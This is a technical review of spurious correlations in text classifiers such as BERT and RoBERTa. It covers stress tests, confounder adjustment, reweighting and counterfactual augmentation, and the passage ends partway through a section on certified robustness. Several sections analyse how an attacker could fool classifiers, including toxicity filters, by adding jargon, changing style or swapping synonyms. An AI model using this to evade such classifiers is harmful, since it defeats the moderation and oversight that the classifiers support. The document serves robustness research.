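A stress test that changes only one feature of a text, like those of Veitch and colleagues, can reveal that a classifier relies on a feature irrelevant to the label. This doesn't work for "not", because removing it often changes the true label, in which case the prediction should change too. Instead, one can keep "not", change the words around it so that the true label changes, and check whether the prediction also changes. But the new words may cause other difficulties.

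Joshi and colleagues show how much this can matter for word overlap, the share of words in the second sentence that also appear in the first. The second sentence more often follows from the first when overlap is high, and models may learn to rely on this. In the HANS test set, all the words of the second sentence appear in the first, but the second sentence often doesn't follow. For example, "The senators helped the managers" doesn't follow from "The senators were helped by the managers". The researchers compared accuracy on HANS with accuracy on MNLI pairs with more than 80% overlap.

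| Model | HANS, entailment | HANS, no entailment | MNLI, entailment | MNLI, no entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2% | 12.9% | 96.4% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9% | 56.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |

When the second sentence didn't follow from the first, RoBERTa-large was right 56.2% of the time on HANS and 93.6% on MNLI. HANS uses passives and adverbs such as "probably" in ways that are rare in MNLI, so unfamiliar grammar may explain part of the difference. But RoBERTa-large was almost always right when the second sentence did follow. If unfamiliar grammar were the only cause, we might expect errors in both directions. The model seems to rely on word overlap when it can't interpret a sentence, and an attacker could choose sentences that trigger this.

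Attempts to remove a feature's influence also work differently for the two kinds of feature. One approach is balancing, which selects training data so that the feature no longer correlates with the label. Joshi and colleagues added "!!" to some MNLI pairs as an irrelevant feature. RoBERTa-large trained on balanced pairs with "!!" did about equally well on pairs without it. But when trained on balanced pairs with high word overlap, a feature of the other kind, it did poorly on pairs with low overlap, especially entailments.

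To classify a pair with high overlap, a model may only need to know that "whole week" and "entire week" mean the same, while for a pair with low overlap it may need to know that northern Canada is cold. Balancing removes the correlation but doesn't teach the model what it needs to know to classify the other group. The experiment exaggerates this problem, because ordinary balancing would keep both groups in the training data.

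Another approach is to erase the feature from the model's internal representation of a text. Joshi and colleagues repeatedly found and removed a direction from which a simple classifier could predict the feature. Fein and colleagues similarly removed a single direction from reward models. In Joshi and colleagues' tests, erasing "!!" barely affected accuracy on the original task, but erasing word overlap greatly reduced accuracy on high-overlap pairs without entailment, the group that had the largest drop.

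It is therefore risky to infer that a model misuses a cue just because the model represents it. A model that understands "not good" must represent "not". After balancing, a simple classifier could still recover word overlap from RoBERTa-large's representation with 91.5% accuracy, compared with 90.5% before. It could also recover "!!" with 97.7% accuracy, even though the model no longer had a reason to use that cue, but another measure suggested that the information had become harder to extract.

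### How much does a word affect the label?

Measuring necessity and sufficiency directly would require people to relabel altered texts. Several methods instead estimate a word's effect from texts that already have labels.

In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) estimate a word's effect on the label by comparing sentences with similar contexts. They match each sentence containing the word with the closest context in which another word takes its place, then average the differences in label. For example, "smoothly under the direction of spielberg" matches "it works under the direction of kevin". Both are positive, so this pair suggests that "spielberg" has no effect. The matches can mislead, though. "It's refreshing to see a movie that" comes from a positive sentence and its match, "it's rare to see a movie that", comes from a negative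 one, but the rest of the second sentence may well be what makes it negative.

Because of such problems, Wang and Culotta use both the estimated effect and measures of match quality to train a second classifier on a few hundred words that people have marked as spurious or genuine. Its AUC ranged from 0.657 to 0.823 on four datasets. Removing the words it classified as spurious improved a sentiment classifier's performance on sentences where those words had been misleading, such as a negative sentence about a Spielberg film. But performance fell on sentences where the words had helped, and because these were more numerous, it also fell overall.

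Some cues should affect a classifier's prediction. In *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, Bansal and Sharma (2023) give the example of IMDB reviews that contain a rating such as "8/10". The rating is useful when the rest of the review is ambiguous, but a classifier may give it too much weight. They therefore estimate how much such a feature changes the label when the other words stay the same, and train the classifier to change its prediction by that amount.

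A simple way to estimate a feature's effect is to train a model g and average g(X, 1) − g(X, 0), the difference between its predictions with and without the feature when the other words X stay the same. This estimate can be badly wrong if the feature usually appears with certain other words, because the model can't easily separate their effects. Bansal and Sharma correct it with a weighted average of the model's errors, giving more weight to texts where the feature's presence or absence is surprising given the other words. In one test with BERT and an artificial word whose true effect was 0.5, the correction reduced the average error from 0.174 to 0.015. In a harder test with DistilBERT, where the other words almost determined whether the artificial word appeared, the error was still 0.156.

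For toxicity labels in CivilComments, the method gave "guys" an effect close to zero, although 58% of the sampled comments containing the word were labeled toxic. It gave "gay" an effect of about 22 percentage points, which Bansal and Sharma suggest may reflect bias among the people who assigned the labels. An effect on the recorded label therefore doesn't prove that the label should depend on the word.

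*CausalSent Interpretable Sentiment Classification with RieszNet* (Frees and Pollack, 2025) applies a similar method to the word "love" in IMDB reviews. Reviews with the word are 18.4 percentage points more likely to be positive, but the word's estimated effect is only 2.9 points. A small effect is plausible because "love" often describes the plot or appears in a title such as *Love Actually*. But the estimate is fragile. In a test with a known effect of 25 points, one version of the model estimated 27 points on average and another estimated −1. The method also needs similar reviews with and without the word, which Frees and Pollack acknowledge are rare when texts are long.

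A word's average effect also depends on the other words in the sentence. Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning*, found that the effect of positive words in Kindle book reviews fell from 0.547 to 0.239 when the rest of the sentence had three more positive words than negative ones. "Excellent" adds little to a sentence that already contains "marvelous", so a method that looks only for large effects might classify the word as spurious.

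Cheng and colleagues propose ranking words by necessity and sufficiency instead. Let p₁ be the chance of a positive label with the word and p₀ the chance without it. If adding the word never makes a positive text negative, then

necessity = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ and sufficiency = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀).

Suppose a word raises the chance of a positive label from 0.3 to 0.8 in a neutral sentence, and from 0.6 to 0.9 in one that already contains praise. Its effect falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and its necessity falls more steeply, from 0.63 to 0.33, because the other praise can make the label positive without it. Its sufficiency rises slightly, from 0.71 to 0.75, so only sufficiency avoids the problem in this example. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption behind the formulas fails for phrases such as "not excellent".

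### Testing what a particular model uses

The estimates above mainly concern the labels, so they don't show what a particular model has learned. Gardner and colleagues tested this by giving models a single word as input. ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, had been trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words most strongly correlated with it and the 50 least correlated. ALBERT gave the label a higher probability for the first group, by 14.7% for entailment, 12.5% for contradiction and 7.9% for neutral. But one-word inputs are unnatural, so the model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

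UNMASK, by Ravuru and Srivastava, edits whole texts instead and automates the search for cues. On MNLI, it first showed GPT-4o batches of examples without their labels and asked for superficial patterns that might correlate with a label. GPT-4o had to write each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, such as a check for "never", "no" or "not" in the second sentence. This produced 625 candidates. UNMASK then checked the code with help from a second language model, Qwen3-32B, and removed duplicates, leaving 172.

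UNMASK then looked for correlations between patterns and labels in one part of the data and repeated the test on a held-back part to guard against coincidences. A pattern passed only if the odds of the label were at least 1.5 times as high when the pattern was present. UNMASK ranked the remaining patterns by the strength of the correlation, how many texts with the label they covered, and how often they predicted the label correctly, and kept the top ten.

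Next, it looked at texts in which the pattern was present but the associated label was wrong. A model that relies on negation words, for example, should mislabel such pairs as contradictions unusually often. All ten patterns passed this check for both BERT and RoBERTa. This doesn't prove that the models rely on the patterns, because something else in those texts might cause the errors.

In the last test, GPT-4o made small edits to the texts to remove a pattern while keeping the true label. The pattern's code confirmed that it was gone, and Qwen3-32B checked that the label still held. UNMASK counted the classifier as using a pattern if removing it lowered the average probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points and the change was statistically significant. Because the edit is supposed to preserve the label, this test can also be used for necessary features.

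By this standard, BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. Removing a word overlap of more than two words lowered BERT's probability of entailment by 15.0 points, and removing negation words from the second sentence lowered its probability of contradiction by 7.9 points. The three patterns that only BERT used were all associated with contradictions. Different models can therefore learn different cues from the same dataset.

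The one pattern that neither model appeared to use had the strongest correlation. When the first sentence contained a word like "always" and the second a word like "never", the odds of a contradiction were ten times as high. Ravuru and Srivastava treat this as evidence that a model doesn't necessarily rely on a strong correlation. But the models may well use this pattern, since the average drop was 7.4 points, almost as large as for negation words. The test had only 27 pairs of texts and, by the researchers' calculation, only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed.

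The positive results depend on whether the edits kept the true labels. One person checked 100 edited texts and judged that 94 kept their labels, including 45 of the 50 from MNLI. The five doubtful MNLI edits slightly changed the meaning, for example by turning "never" into "rarely". If a model rightly lowered its probability by 80 points on a tenth of the texts, the average would fall by 8 points, about as much as the measured effect of negation words. This probably doesn't explain all the results, since the same edits barely changed RoBERTa's predictions for three of the patterns that affected BERT.

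UNMASK often removed several patterns at once, which makes each one's effect look larger. On CivilComments, both models appeared to use all ten patterns, but when UNMASK tried to remove one at a time, BERT passed the test for only nine. Six of the ten patterns included names of religious, racial or other groups, although UNMASK had no information about which groups a comment mentioned. Insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, but they are hard to call spurious because an insult is often what makes a comment toxic.

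The patterns can also help repair a classifier. Ravuru and Srivastava used them to select balanced groups of comments and retrained only BERT's final layer. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. Earlier researchers had reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.1% using hand-labelled groups. Testing which patterns the model used added little to the gain, since using all ten patterns already gave 70.7%.

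### Why the sentiment result says little about jargon

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran UNMASK on two collections of film reviews, IMDB and SST-2. It selected ten patterns for each, but only eight on IMDB and five on SST-2 had enough examples to test. BERT used none of the tested patterns by UNMASK's standard. Removing a pattern changed the predicted probability by an average of 0.67 points on IMDB and 0.26 on SST-2. The researchers trained only one model on each dataset.

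This result doesn't rule out that sentiment classifiers rely on superficial cues, because nearly all the patterns were lists of words that express a verdict, such as "superb, excellent, wonderful" or "bad, worst, terrible". An edit that removes "excellent" but keeps the review positive will leave or add other praise, so the prediction should stay the same. The result shows that BERT doesn't need a particular word of praise, but it may still use such words. When the researchers erased the directions associated with the eight IMDB patterns from BERT's representation, accuracy fell from 92.1% to 72.2%.

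None of the patterns concerned jargon, sentence length or formality. UNMASK keeps only the ten highest-ranked patterns, and in film reviews most of these are likely to be words of praise or blame. If professional and amateur reviewers differ as little in vocabulary as Zaras found, jargon is unlikely to be among them.

Ravuru and Srivastava say that UNMASK can't find biases based on style or topic, because nobody can write them as exact rules. Features that a program can count are less of a problem. In a set of chatbot answers that people had compared, UNMASK found that length and formatting correlated with people's choices, though the researchers didn't test whether any model used these features. A list of film terms would also be a valid rule, so a developer could write one by hand and test it with UNMASK's later steps.

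Formality and a professional critic's sentence structure are harder to test because no rule defines them. Code can't confirm that an edit removed the style and left everything else alone, so a language model or human readers have to check. UNMASK also only removes patterns, whereas an attacker may want to add jargon to a plain review. A classifier might still confidently label a harsh review negative after its jargon is removed, but change its label for a mildly positive review when jargon is added.

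## Does adjusting for the confounder in training make a classifier robust?

UNMASK can only find styles that an exact rule describes, but a developer may know who wrote each text or where it came from. For example, a developer who knows which film reviews are by professionals can correct for profession without discovering that professionals use jargon.

Landeiro and Culotta (2018), in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, base their correction for confounders on back-door adjustment. They address a form of drift called confounding shift, rather than attacks. For example, suppose that 90% of the women and 50% of the men in a training set of Twitter users smoke. A classifier will learn to treat words that women use more often as signs of smoking. If only 10% of the women it later classifies smoke, those words will mislead it.

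### The confounder as an extra input

The method requires a record of the confounder z for every training text, but not for the texts the classifier labels later. The developer first fits a model of p(y | x, z), the probability of label y given both the text x and the confounder. Landeiro and Culotta use logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word in the text and converts the total into a probability. They give it z as an additional input. Next, the developer estimates p(z) as the share of training texts with each value of z. For a new text, whose z is unknown, the classifier makes one prediction for each possible value and averages them:

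p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, z) p(z).

This is the formula for P(y | do(x)), but Landeiro and Culotta use it only to make predictions more stable, not to draw causal conclusions.

Take the film review whose content alone makes it 60% likely to be positive. In the archive of 1,000 reviews, an ordinary classifier gives it a 70% chance of being positive in plain style and 42% with jargon. Once the classifier has the reviewer's profession as an input, jargon adds no information, and the chance of a positive label is 34% for a professional and 74% for anyone else. Professionals wrote 40% of the reviews, so the adjusted prediction is 0.4 × 0.34 + 0.6 × 0.74, or about 58%. This prediction is the same with or without jargon, so an attacker would gain nothing by adding it.

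This ideal case assumes that the model estimates p(y | x, z) perfectly and that jargon is unrelated to the verdict within each group of reviewers.

### Why the words lose their weight

Econometricians call the error that the method corrects omitted-variable bias. Suppose that a label depends on a word x and a confounder z,

y = β₀ + β₁x + β₂z + ε,

and that the word also helps to predict the confounder,

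z = δ₀ + δ₁x + τ,

where ε and τ are random errors. A model without z has to explain y from x alone. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

y = (β₀ + β₂δ₀) + (β₁ + β₂δ₁)x + (ε + β₂τ).

The word's weight is now β₁ + β₂δ₁ instead of β₁. The bias, β₂δ₁, is the product of the confounder's association with the label and its association with the word, so it is zero if either association is zero.

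In the film archive, y is 1 for a negative review, x is 1 for jargon and z is 1 for a professional reviewer. Jargon has no effect of its own, so β₁ is 0. Professionals' reviews are negative 75% of the time and other people's 35%, so β₂ is 0.40. Professionals wrote 84.2% of the reviews with jargon and 12.9% of the plain reviews, so δ₁ is 0.713. The product β₂δ₁ is 0.285, which is the whole gap between the share of reviews with jargon that are negative (68.7%) and the share of plain reviews that are (40.2%).

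Adding one or two inputs can change Landeiro and Culotta's text classifier a lot, even though it already has thousands of word inputs, because their logistic regression penalizes the square of every weight. When one input predicts the label well, the model can give smaller weights to all the words that had been standing in for it. Researchers usually regard this effect, known as undertraining, as a fault. In one early self-driving system, a ditch beside the road predicted the right steering so well that the system drove poorly where there was no ditch. Landeiro and Culotta cause undertraining on purpose by including the confounder as an input, so that the model relies on it and gives less weight to the words that reveal it.

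Increasing the input for a text's value of z, which is normally 1, makes the effect stronger. If the input is 10, a weight one tenth as large has the same influence on the prediction and incurs one hundredth of the penalty. The model then relies more on z and less on the related words.

The final averaging step never changes which of two texts scores higher. The model gives each word the same weight whatever the value of z, so the average rises whenever the total weight of a text's words rises. Nearly all the robustness therefore has to come from the word weights learned in training.

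### Tests with a changing confounder

In the main test, the classifier had to predict whether a Twitter user was in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as the confounder. Landeiro and Culotta collected tweets from 6,000 users and inferred gender from first names. They selected training and test users so that the link between gender and city differed between the two sets, while the overall shares of each gender and city stayed the same. In the most extreme cases, 90% of the men in one set were New Yorkers, compared with 10% in the other.

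When the shift was large, the strong version of the adjustment was about 20 percentage points more accurate than plain logistic regression and about 15 points more accurate than the weak version. When there was no shift, it lost at most about 2 points of accuracy. As the theory predicts, words that reveal the city, such as "brooklyn" and "dodgers", kept most of their weight, while the weights of words that reveal gender, such as "bestie" and "makeup", fell close to zero.

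The gains were much smaller on IMDb film reviews, where the label was the reviewer's verdict and the confounder was whether the film was horror. Accuracy varied by only a few points however the link between label and confounder changed. Landeiro and Culotta attribute this to the small number of horror films in the data. Across both datasets, the strong adjustment did significantly better than plain logistic regression at 19 of 32 levels of shift and significantly worse at 8, mostly where the shift was small.

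These shifts were artificial, but the researchers also found natural ones. They trained classifiers to predict the party of members of the US Congress from tweets written in late 2013, with the topic (health care or anything else) as the confounder. They then tested the classifiers on tweets from 2014 to 2016, when the link between party and topic was sometimes different. Plain logistic regression's F1 score fell from 0.785 where the link was unchanged to 0.64 where it had changed most. The adjusted classifier scored about the same without a shift and about 8 points higher under the largest one.

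A test on speeches in the Canadian parliament shows a limit of the method. The classifier had to tell Liberals from Conservatives, and the confounder was whether the speaker's party was in government. The Liberals governed in the first parliament and the Conservatives in the later one, so a classifier trained on the first could mistake the language of government for the language of Liberals.

When the training data included only five members of the later parliament, the adjustment was less accurate than discarding data until party and government status were unrelated. It became more accurate than that method only once there were 58 such members. In the first parliament, every Liberal was in government and every Conservative in opposition, so the data contained no speeches by a Liberal in opposition. If z alone determines the label, the model can ignore the speech, and averaging over z then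 gives every speaker nearly the same prediction. The formula therefore requires at least some texts for each combination of label and confounder.

### When adjustment does harm

Landeiro and Culotta also adjusted for two confounders at once in Yelp reviews labelled positive or negative. When the confounders were business type and location, adjustment raised the F1 score by up to 15% and never lowered it by more than 2%. When the reviewer's gender replaced location, adjusting for business type still helped, but under a shift in gender the adjusted classifier did slightly worse than the unadjusted one.

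The researchers call this over-adjustment. Yelp reviews reveal little about gender, and a classifier trained to predict gender from the text had an F1 score of only 0.64. In the formula above, δ₁ is therefore close to zero and there is almost no bias to remove, but the model still has extra inputs that it can overfit.

This may limit the method's value for film jargon. If jargon is as weakly related to profession as Zaras's word counts suggest, adjusting for profession will hardly change jargon's weight. The adjustment would have more to correct in sentence structure, which distinguished expert from lay reviews much better in Jiang and Diesner's data. But the simplest version of logistic regression can't represent sentence structure, because its only inputs are which words occur.

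### When nobody recorded the confounder

Many datasets don't include information about each text's author. In *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*, Landeiro and Culotta (2017) therefore predicted the confounder with a second classifier, trained on other texts where it was known. Using those predictions directly in the adjustment worked badly, because wrong guesses about gender make the correlation between gender and label look weaker than it is. The model then gives too little weight to gender and too much to the related words.

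Their remedy first estimates the true correlation. If r′ is the correlation between the label and the predicted gender, V_e the variance of the errors in predicting gender, and V_z the variance of gender itself, the estimate is

r = r′ √(1 + V_e / V_z).

The method then changes some of the predicted genders until their correlation with the label matches r, while keeping them as plausible as possible. With a gender classifier that was wrong about 20% of the time, the method raised the F1 score for predicting a user's city by 10 to 15 points under the largest shifts. This was close to the result with the recorded genders.

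The correction stopped helping when the gender classifier's F1 score fell below about 0.65. It also worked less well for predicting whether Twitter users smoked, where it lowered performance by about 5 points when there was no shift.

Profession might be easier to predict than gender. Jiang and Diesner's classifier distinguished expert film reviews from lay ones with an F1 score well above that threshold, although where the reviews were published may have helped. But to adjust for profession, someone still has to suspect that it matters and find a set of reviews by known professionals.

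### Clinical notes and language models

Medical researchers face the problem when they combine records from several hospitals. In *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) studied notes on patients' social history from two sources, one for chronic pain patients and one for intensive care patients. The task was to detect drug abuse, which appeared in 41.1% of the first source's notes and 19.8% of the second's. They think this gap reflects how people chose notes for the dataset, not how common drug abuse was in each place. Even if selection produced much of the correlation between source and drug abuse, recording each note's source allows the same adjustment.

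They trained on data in which 50% of the notes from the first source and 20% from the second were positive, then varied those rates in the test data. They measured performance as the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if the classifier ranks every positive note above every negative one. With single words as inputs, the adjusted classifier stayed between 0.90 and 0.94, while the unadjusted one ranged from 0.87 to 0.95. The adjustment helped when positive notes became more common in the second source. It lowered performance by 0.01 to 0.02 when positive notes became even more concentrated in the first source, because relying on the source helps in that case.

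Ding and colleagues also tested the adjustment with Sentence-BERT, a language model that turns a text into a list of 384 numbers. The adjustment again helped in one direction and slightly hurt in the other, but performance under large shifts was less stable than with single words. Information about the source may be spread over all 384 numbers, leaving no separate group of inputs, like the words "bestie" and "makeup", whose weights can shrink.

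Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts*, extended the tests to Llama 2. They fitted a line relating performance to the size of the shift, so a slope of zero would mean a perfectly stable classifier. In one setting, the adjustment reduced the slope for Sentence-BERT from 0.035 to 0.005. Without adjustment, Llama 2 was more stable than Sentence-BERT but only slightly more stable than a classifier using single words (0.012 against 0.016 in one comparison). The adjustment changed Llama 2's stability relatively little.

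Both studies kept the language model fixed and trained only a logistic regression on top of it. Developers often train the whole model instead, as *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) did with BERT on six tasks. In the training data, 20% of the texts from one source and 80% from the other had a positive label. The test data reversed these rates. Sometimes the texts were grouped by another attribute instead of source, such as a patient's sex.

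The table gives the percentage of correct predictions on whichever source the classifier handled worse, which Tan and colleagues call worst-group accuracy. Their groups seem to be sources rather than combinations of source and label, because changing how common each combination is would not systematically change the classifier's accuracy on it.

| Task | Source or attribute | Ordinary training | Discarding data | Back-door adjustment |
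|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse in clinical notes | Institution | 83 | 87 | 52 |
| Death in hospital | Type of admission | 37 | 47 | not reported |
| Death in hospital | Patient's sex | 28 | 51 | 39 |
| Hate speech | Dataset | 51 | 61 | 53 |
| Entailment in MNLI | Fiction or another genre | 36 | 63 | 33 |
| Toxic comments | Mention of Black people | 51 | 72 | 38 |

Back-door adjustment did worse than ordinary training on three of the five tasks with results, and much worse on the clinical notes, where it had worked well before. The comparison is a little unfair, since the researchers tuned the other methods but ran this one with default settings. They left it out of their main results because its inventors hadn't designed it for models trained end to end. A plausible reason it did worse is that BERT can change how it represents the text, so adding the source as an input doesn't simply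 take weight away from a few words.

Discarding data did best or tied for best on most tasks. In the film archive, professionals wrote 300 negative and 100 positive reviews, and others wrote 210 negative and 390 positive ones. Keeping 100 reviews from each of these four groups removes the link between profession and verdict. Jargon then appears in 90 of the 200 negative reviews and 90 of the 200 positive ones, so it no longer helps a classifier predict the verdict. But this discards 600 of the 1,000 reviews, and with a rare confounder, or several at once, too few texts may remain. On Landeiro and Culotta's IMDb data, this approach was about ten points less accurate than the others.

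More elaborate methods helped little. One of them, a penalty on the distance between the two sources' texts, raised the average over the first three source-based tasks only from 57% to 58%. This penalty is similar to the independence penalties of Veitch and colleagues, but the result is not a fair test of those. Under Tan and colleagues' theory, the penalty should compare texts with the same label, whereas the one they describe compares all texts from one source with all texts from the other.

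Even the best method left large losses, and the 47% on predicting death by type of admission is worse than guessing. BERT and Llama 2 are old models, so these experiments don't settle how well adjustment works on the representations of current language models.

### Reweighting texts without a record of the cue

All of these methods need a record of the confounder, or at least a good guess at it. In *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, Zhou and Zhu (2024) try to work without such a record. Their Causally Calibrated Robust Classifier (CCR) uses a model's mistakes to infer which texts go against a cue.

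CCR first trains BERT with an added penalty that discourages correlations between the features in its last layer. Within each class, it then sorts the training texts into those the model classified correctly and those it didn't. If a model relies on jargon, its mistakes should include many positive reviews with jargon. CCR therefore gives each group a weight inversely proportional to its size, so that the mistakes count for more, and retrains only the final weights.

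The retraining also rewards features that are both necessary and sufficient for the label. CCR estimates this by setting one feature at a time to zero and measuring how the prediction changes. Because the test uses the model's predictions instead of the true label, it measures what the classifier relies on, so a jargon feature that strongly influences the classifier would also score well.

The printed formula also subtracts the wrong term. The probability that a feature is necessary and sufficient for the correct label is at least the chance of that label with the feature minus its chance without it, but the formula subtracts the chance of a wrong label without the feature. If a feature had no effect on a text that the model classified correctly with 90% confidence, its score would be 0.8 instead of zero. This may be a misprint, but if the program uses the same formula, its measure of causality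 is wrong.

Zhou and Zhu tested CCR on the Yelp reviews that Llama 2 had rewritten in the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway. They kept only two-star reviews, where Hemingway's style was more common, and four-star reviews, where Shakespeare's was more common. Worst-group accuracy, where each group here is a combination of style and rating, rose from 85.0% with ordinary training to 88.7% with CCR, and overall accuracy rose from 92.0% to 92.6%. Two earlier methods that also give more weight to a model's mistakes reached at most 85.8% in the worst group.

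Only the combination of CCR's parts raised worst-group accuracy above 88%. Alone, the penalty on correlated features brought it to 86.6%, the reward for necessary and sufficient features to 85.8%, and the reweighting to 85.7%. These percentages are consistent with worst groups of roughly 230 to 240 reviews, so the total gain is about nine reviews. Zhou and Zhu ran each experiment once, and chance could produce a difference of that size.

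CCR had a larger effect on natural data. On CivilComments, it raised worst-group accuracy from 57.4% to 70.7% but lowered overall accuracy from 92.6% to 90.0%. This was slightly better than two methods that use information about which comments mention a demographic group. On MNLI, where the cue is negation, worst-group accuracy rose from 67.9% to 75.2%.

These results suggest that a model's mistakes can partly replace a record of which texts contain the cue. This works only if the training data include texts that go against the cue and the model gets them wrong. In the Yelp data, about a quarter of the two-star reviews imitated Shakespeare. If all of them had imitated Hemingway, there would have been no such texts to give more weight to.

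Worst-group accuracy also limits how many errors an attacker can cause by changing a review's style, but this limit is weaker than it may seem. Suppose an attacker can choose between a Shakespeare and a Hemingway version of each review, and the classifier gets at most 11.3% of the reviews in each group wrong. The attacker can then make it fail on at most 22.6% of the reviews with a given rating, which would happen if its mistakes on the two versions never overlapped. Accuracy would still be at least 77%. With nine styles and the same error rate for each, the errors could add up to more than 100%, so this reasoning no longer guarantees any accuracy. It also doesn't apply to styles that weren't tested.

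### Adding reviews with the verdict reversed

A developer can also break the link between style and label by changing the content. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) reverses the verdict of each training review and adds the edited copy to the training data with the opposite label. For example, "This was a free book that sounded boring to me" becomes a positive example when "interesting" replaces "boring". The word "free", which was more common in negative reviews, now appears once with each label in this pair.

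If this worked perfectly, nobody would need to record the confounder or know the cue. In the film archive, 261 reviews with jargon are negative and 119 are positive. Adding a reversed copy of each would give 380 negative and 380 positive reviews with jargon. Sentence length, formality and any other feature the edits left alone would be balanced in the same way.

Wang and Culotta choose which words to replace by looking for sentences with opposite labels that are almost identical apart from one word, such as "This was an amazing book" and "This was a boring book". They then replace the chosen words with antonyms from a dictionary. On IMDb, people agreed that 27 of the 32 words selected this way should determine the label.

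They tested logistic regression on ordinary reviews and on reviews that people had edited to reverse the verdict. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Added training examples | IMDb, ordinary | IMDb, reversed | Kindle, ordinary | Kindle, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 | 61.5 | 88.8 | 51.4 |
| Automatic edits, words chosen automatically | 74.2 | 74.4 | 86.6 | 62.4 |
| Automatic edits, words chosen by people from the whole vocabulary | 77.3 | 85.7 | 75.2 | 72.0 |
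| Edits by people | 81.8 | 86.9 | not available | not available |

The automatic edits made the classifier much better at recognising a reversed verdict, but worse on ordinary reviews. Wang and Culotta say accuracy fell there because spurious cues still help on ordinary reviews. That can't be the whole explanation, because examples edited by people improved accuracy on reversed reviews even more and did not reduce it on ordinary ones. Clumsy substitutions, or words of praise and blame that the program missed, may account for much of the drop.

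The spurious weights also shrank only partly. In one comparison, the weight of "free" went from −1.41 to −0.92, so an attacker could still use the word to make a positive book review look negative. Evaluative jargon is even harder to handle, because a program that reverses every ordinary insult in a review but leaves "overexposed" trains the classifier to treat that complaint as neutral.

The test is almost the opposite of an attack on style. The editors changed the verdict and kept most of the other words, so the correct label changed, whereas an attacker changes the other words and leaves the verdict and its label the same. High accuracy on the edited texts suggests that a classifier relies more on content, but it doesn't measure how easily a new style can cause errors.

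### Drift tests don't include an attacker

Researchers simulate confounding shift by selecting different texts, not by editing them as an attacker would. A classifier can therefore have stable accuracy under every simulated shift and still be easy to fool with a few edits.

Small weights that remain after adjustment can add up. Suppose adjustment has reduced the weights of twenty style words so that each word lowers the log-odds of a positive label by only 0.05. An ordinary text contains a few of them, along with style words that push the other way, so they hardly affect the prediction. An attacker who adds all twenty lowers the log-odds by 1, which reduces a 60% chance of a positive label to 36%.

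Adjustment also keeps words that remain informative once the confounder is known, and an attacker may be able to change those too. In the Twitter experiment, "brooklyn" kept most of its weight because it is a good sign that a user lives in New York, but a user in Los Angeles can also write it. A user could fake nearly every word that helps predict this label. Film reviews are safer from this, because replacing "boring" with "interesting" usually changes the verdict a reader would infer.

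Styles missing from the training data add a further difficulty. A classifier that uses single words ignores any word that wasn't in its training data, so new jargon can't add misleading evidence, though it can replace words the classifier relies on. BERT, however, assigns a representation to any text, and none of these training methods controls how it handles a style unlike those of the recorded groups. For example, adjusting for profession accounts for the differences between the professionals and amateurs in the archive, but not for a review written to sound like a legal contract.

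Landeiro and Culotta, Ding and colleagues, and Tan and colleagues tested only shifts in existing texts. Zhou and Zhu tested two styles that were both in the training data, and Wang and Culotta tested reversed verdicts. None of them searched for the most damaging change of style for each text, so there is no figure for these methods' accuracy under such an attack. Tests of detectors such as SheepDog, which train on restyled articles with unchanged labels, come closer because they alter the style, but the researchers chose the test styles in advance instead of searching for the worst one for each article.

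## Can random noise guarantee robustness to changes of style?

Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated set alters a prediction. It covers an attacker who searches for the most damaging edit within that set, which tests of drift do not. Zhao and colleagues offer this guarantee with Causal Intervention by Semantic Smoothing (CISS), the defence they present alongside the jargon example. CISS adds random noise to a classifier's internal representation of a text and averages the predictions. They argue that averaging also removes the influence of confounders.

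### How averaging over noise stabilises a prediction

CISS builds on randomized smoothing, which researchers first used to protect image classifiers. The method works on classifiers whose input is a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image. It makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each copy, and classifies them all. The noise is drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier's answer is the most common label.

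A small change to the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly. The new cloud overlaps with most of the old one, so the shares of the labels can't change much. If p_A is the share of the most common label and p_B the share of the runner-up, the answer stays the same for every input within a distance

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability p.

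Suppose σ is 1, and the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies positive and 10% negative. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so R is 1.28. Moving the input by a distance of 1 could at worst reduce the positive share to 61%, and moving it by 1.28 could reduce it to 50%, where the answer might change. The formula makes no assumptions about how the classifier works, so it applies to large neural networks as well as simple ones.

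### From word swaps to distances

Gaussian noise can't be added directly to words, so CISS first turns the text x into a list of numbers s(x) with an encoder, a small convolutional network. It then adds the noise to s(x). A second convolutional network, the decoder, converts the result into the input format BERT uses, and BERT predicts the label.

The radius R is useful only if we know how far an attacker can move s(x). CISS considers attackers who replace words with similar ones from a table in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019). The table gives each word up to eight neighbours, such as "movies" for "films". Such swaps can fool a classifier. In one of that paper's examples, an ordinarily trained network correctly labelled a review containing "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but labelled it positive when "discovered"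 replaced "found".

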